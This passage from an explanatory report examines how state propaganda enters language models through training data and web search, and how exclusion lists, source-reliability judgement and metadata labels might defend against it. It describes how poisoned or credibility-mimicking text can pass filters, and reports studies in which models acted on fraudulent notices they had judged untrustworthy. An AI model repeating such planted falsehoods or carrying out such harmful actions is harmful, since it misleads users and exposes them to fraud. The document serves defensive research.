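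Developers could find more of the copies by searching for propaganda's wording, as Waight and colleagues did. Filtering this way would also remove articles that quote the propaganda to refute it, and it would miss translations and paraphrases. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass an automated screen of its content and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

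### Exclusion lists for web search

A company can apply the same kind of list to a chatbot's search results, which requires far fewer resources than filtering a corpus and takes effect at once. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites that hostile states use to plant claims, and calls it a partial solution. When GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it.

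The answers themselves hardly changed. They agreed with the disputed claim in 10 of 34 cases in one condition and 13 in the other, which is too few cases to show a difference. Claude may have found the same claims on sites that were not on the list. The questions also came from data voids, where removing bad pages does not add reliable ones to replace them.

NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes a system that used ratings of 35,000 publishers to keep unreliable sites out of a model's answers. When a question matched a false claim in NewsGuard's database, the system also gave the model NewsGuard's explanation of why the claim was false. NewsGuard reports that on 30 prompts about Russian claims, the system never repeated a falsehood, while ten leading chatbots did so 20% of the time.

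NewsGuard sells both the ratings and the corrections, and it tested the system on false claims that it already tracked. The test therefore shows that a model can use a correction when it has one, but not how the system would handle a claim too new to have a correction. NewsGuard did not report separate results for each kind of data. In GDI's trial, excluding sites alone made no clear difference, which suggests that the corrections may have done more than the ratings.

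### Whether models weigh their sources

A list treats every page on a site alike and does not cover sites that nobody has rated yet. A model that could judge sources itself would be more flexible. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues tested this ability in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), running nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as how many pupils per teacher Angola had in 1984. Then they told it that a named news site gave a certain figure, and asked it to answer again. The figure was the true value multiplied by one-third, one-half, one, two or three.

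The researchers used 132 real news sites with known reliability scores. The scores combine several rating systems that broadly agree, so they do not depend on one organisation's opinion. The researchers calculated three main measures from the models' answers.

*Source discernment* is the rank correlation between how much a model changes its answer and how reliable the source is. It is 1 if more reliable sources always produce larger changes, and 0 if reliability makes no difference.

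*Truth discernment* is the rank correlation between the size of the change and how much closer the claim is to the truth than the model's first answer:

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|.

Suppose the true value is 50 and the model first answers 60. A claim of 50 has an improvement of 10, and a claim of 100 has an improvement of 10 − 50 = −40. A discerning model would change its answer more for the first claim than for the second.

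*Correct defence* is how often a model that starts with the right answer keeps it when a source gives a wrong one.

All 13 models had a source discernment between 0.02 and 0.06, so they changed their answers barely more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. This correlation could hide a real preference, because changes are naturally larger on questions with larger numbers. But the researchers also compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same degree of distortion. The more reliable source produced the larger change in only 51% or 52% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small.

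The models were not much better at following the truth. The table shows what happened to their first answers, with the last column calculated separately for correct and wrong ones.

| First answer | What the model did next | Share of all trials | Share of trials with that first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Kept it | 28.3% | 77.5% |
| Correct | Abandoned it | 8.2% | 22.5% |
| Wrong | Moved towards the truth | 21.3% | 33.5% |
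| Wrong | Did not move | 20.1% | 31.7% |
| Wrong | Moved away from the truth | 22.1% | 34.8% |

When a model started with a wrong answer, the new information made it worse slightly more often than better. This result depends partly on the study's design, because about four in five of the claims were false. A chatbot whose search results were mostly accurate would improve more often, even if it couldn't judge them.

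Larger and newer models had better truth discernment but not better source discernment. GPT-5 had the highest truth discernment, at 0.22, and kept 92% of its correct answers, but its source discernment was only 0.03. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model detect claims that contradict what it has learned, whereas judging a source requires knowledge about that particular source. The newest model tested was GPT-5, released in 2025, so current models may differ.

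Missing knowledge is only part of the problem. The models had some information about the sources, but used it mainly when a prompt drew attention to it. When the researchers had the models rate each source before answering again, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the real scores. The ratings also had a correlation of 0.46 with the changes in the models' answers, which suggests that the models relied on them to some extent. Source discernment rose to 0.09, which is still low.

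The questions may make this look worse than it is, because a site that publishes falsehoods about elections may still report the number of pupils per teacher correctly. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that a source can be more credible on some subjects than on others. They also found that models made the best use of new information on the kinds of question where their first answers were already most accurate. This is more worrying for data voids, because models were worst at judging outside claims on the questions they were least able to answer correctly on their own.

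### Knowing a bad source and using it anyway

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models whole documents instead of a single attributed figure and told them to ignore untrustworthy sources. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of different sources, from encyclopedias to anonymous conspiracy texts, and each had a label naming its supposed source. In one example, an encyclopedia entry gives an institute's budget as $11 billion, while a piece of fan fiction puts it at $9.5 billion.

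The models did fairly well when a good source contradicted a bad one, especially models that reason at length before answering. They did much worse when only the bad source had an answer. They should then have answered "I don't know", but every model repeated the bad source's information more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost every time. All of them could identify the better sources when asked directly. As in the tests by Ashkinaze and colleagues, larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones from the same family.

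The failure with a single bad source matters especially in data voids. A model that could only compare sources would still have repeated the claims about bixonimania.

The two tests seem to give different results for conflicting sources, as Ashkinaze and colleagues found almost no sensitivity to reliability. But the contrasts in the SMeL Test were much stronger, and the models could also see how each document was written. When Ahdritz and Kleiman used pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, the models made more mistakes. The researchers suggest this is because the reliable and unreliable articles were written in similar styles.

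Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, help to explain the difference. They gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts in identical tables and attributed each table to an invented source. Most preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. Models therefore respond to the type of source even when the style is the same, but they may barely distinguish a good newspaper from a bad one.

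Access to many good sources does not always help either. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented webs totaling 15,476 articles and let six models search them almost without limit. Several independent articles supported the true claims. When the researchers placed one plausible false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The models rarely searched further when sources disagreed, and they remained confident in their wrong answers.

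A model that distrusts a claim also has to act accordingly. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, gave five models false notices, such as fraudulent payment requests, and asked them to rate each one's credibility. A simulated user then asked the model to act on the notice. Even when a model had rated a notice untrustworthy, it carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Harmful actions were an average of 15 percentage points more common without the rating step.

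A simple warning about misinformation helped most of the models, but sometimes made them much worse at responding to genuine information. It reduced Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also reduced its correct responses to genuine notices from 89% to 48%. Teaching a model to distrust everything therefore loses true information along with the false, as a broad filter does.

### Labels on the training text

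A model might learn to use its sources better if the training text showed where each page came from. Developers usually mix pages together for pretraining without labeling who published them. In principle, labels could solve the problem of the obscure question, where the training text contains three true statements and 17 false ones. If only the true statements carry the addresses of reliable sites, a model can learn what such sites tend to publish. A developer could then put a reliable site's address before the user's question, and a frequency-matching model would give the true answer.

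Recent experiments have tested labels mainly as a way to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes training models with each page's web address in front of its text. The last 10% of training left out the addresses so that the models would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way performed as well as an ordinary one while using a third less data. Adding an address to a prompt could also change how the model behaved.

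Scrambled addresses helped as well, so the label seems to work mainly by grouping pages from the same source. A model can therefore benefit without information about a site's reputation. But grouping pages does not show which sources are right, so the model would have to learn that from how well each source agrees with the rest of its training text.

Results for other labels are mixed. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, while quality and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later reported that these labels can also help if they are detailed enough.

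Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compares models trained on artificial languages with and without labels. Given a short prompt, the models trained with labels were worse at inferring what kind of text it was. Many questions to chatbots are short and include nothing about sources, so a model that depends on labels might handle them less well.

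None of these experiments tested whether labels make a model more truthful when its sources disagree. The most direct evidence comes from earlier, smaller experiments. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers trained models on two invented news sources that described the same chatbots differently. Other training examples agreed with one source more often than with the other, and the models learned to give the more reliable source's answers. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports a similar effect with random tags instead of names. After learning which tag marked the more useful statements, the model absorbed more from new statements with that tag.

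In *Believe It or Not*, by contrast, it made little difference whether false documents named famous institutions or none. This is probably because models in the 2023 experiments could compare each source with other evidence, while the training text contains no such evidence about a famous name in a false document. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the implanted beliefs somewhat, so style may matter more than names.

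Labels can also help developers repair a model after training. With *DebugLM* (2026), a model learns to report which training dataset an answer came from, and developers can then correct for that dataset without retraining. This could help them trace a problem to one supplier of example conversations. It would be less useful for tracing a falsehood to one page in a web crawl if the whole crawl counts as a single dataset.

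### When propaganda imitates reliable sources

Filters and models both rate reliability by signs that usually accompany it, such as a site's address, its writing style or its agreement with other pages. A propagandist can copy many of these signs without becoming more truthful, so false text can get past the filter and be treated by the model as coming from a good source. If three of the 17 false statements appeared on sites that a model grouped with reliable ones, that group would contain as many false statements as true ones. A frequency-matching model would then give the false answer half the time, even with labels.

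Some signs of credibility are easy to copy. Schuster and colleagues made up newspaper names from common patterns, such as a town's name followed by "Herald", and models still preferred these papers to individuals as sources. *Formality is Favored* (2024) reports that when training texts conflict, models tend to learn from those that read like newspapers or scientific reports, perhaps because such texts usually agree with the rest of the data. The Russian campaign Doppelganger already imitates Western news sites to deceive human readers. Images may also be used to mislead models. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that models that process both images and text attach credibility to news brands, and warns that people could exploit this to make dubious content look reliable.

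Agreement between pages is also easy to fake. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from less credible sources could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. Further training reduced this effect by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences. A model that resists repetition still needs to recognise when several pages have copied the same original. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests this by asking models to trace claims through chains of reports. In its basic test, four models identified every source's type correctly, but others mistook relayed reports for first-hand testimony.

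A record of accuracy is harder to imitate, but it is an average over everything a source publishes. Suppose a site carries 990 accurate articles on sport and business and 10 false ones about a neighbouring country. The site is 99% accurate overall, and a model that relied on that figure would accept all ten falsehoods. Kearns and Li's limit has the same weakness, since a low average error can hide complete failure on a rare topic. Rating a source separately for each subject would help, but Ashkinaze and colleagues note that no such ratings exist on a large scale.

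These defences still make propaganda campaigns harder to run. A campaign that has to build up a good record must publish a great deal of accurate text, which crawlers will also collect, and it loses the benefit of that work once investigators expose the site. The Pravda network's low-effort copying would not earn it a good record.

A list of approved sites is harder to get around than a list of banned ones, because an impostor cannot normally publish at a real newspaper's address. But an approved list would exclude most of the web, and smaller languages with few recognised outlets might lose the largest share of their text. Falsehoods can also enter through an approved site, as bixonimania did when a paper in *Cureus* cited the fake trial.
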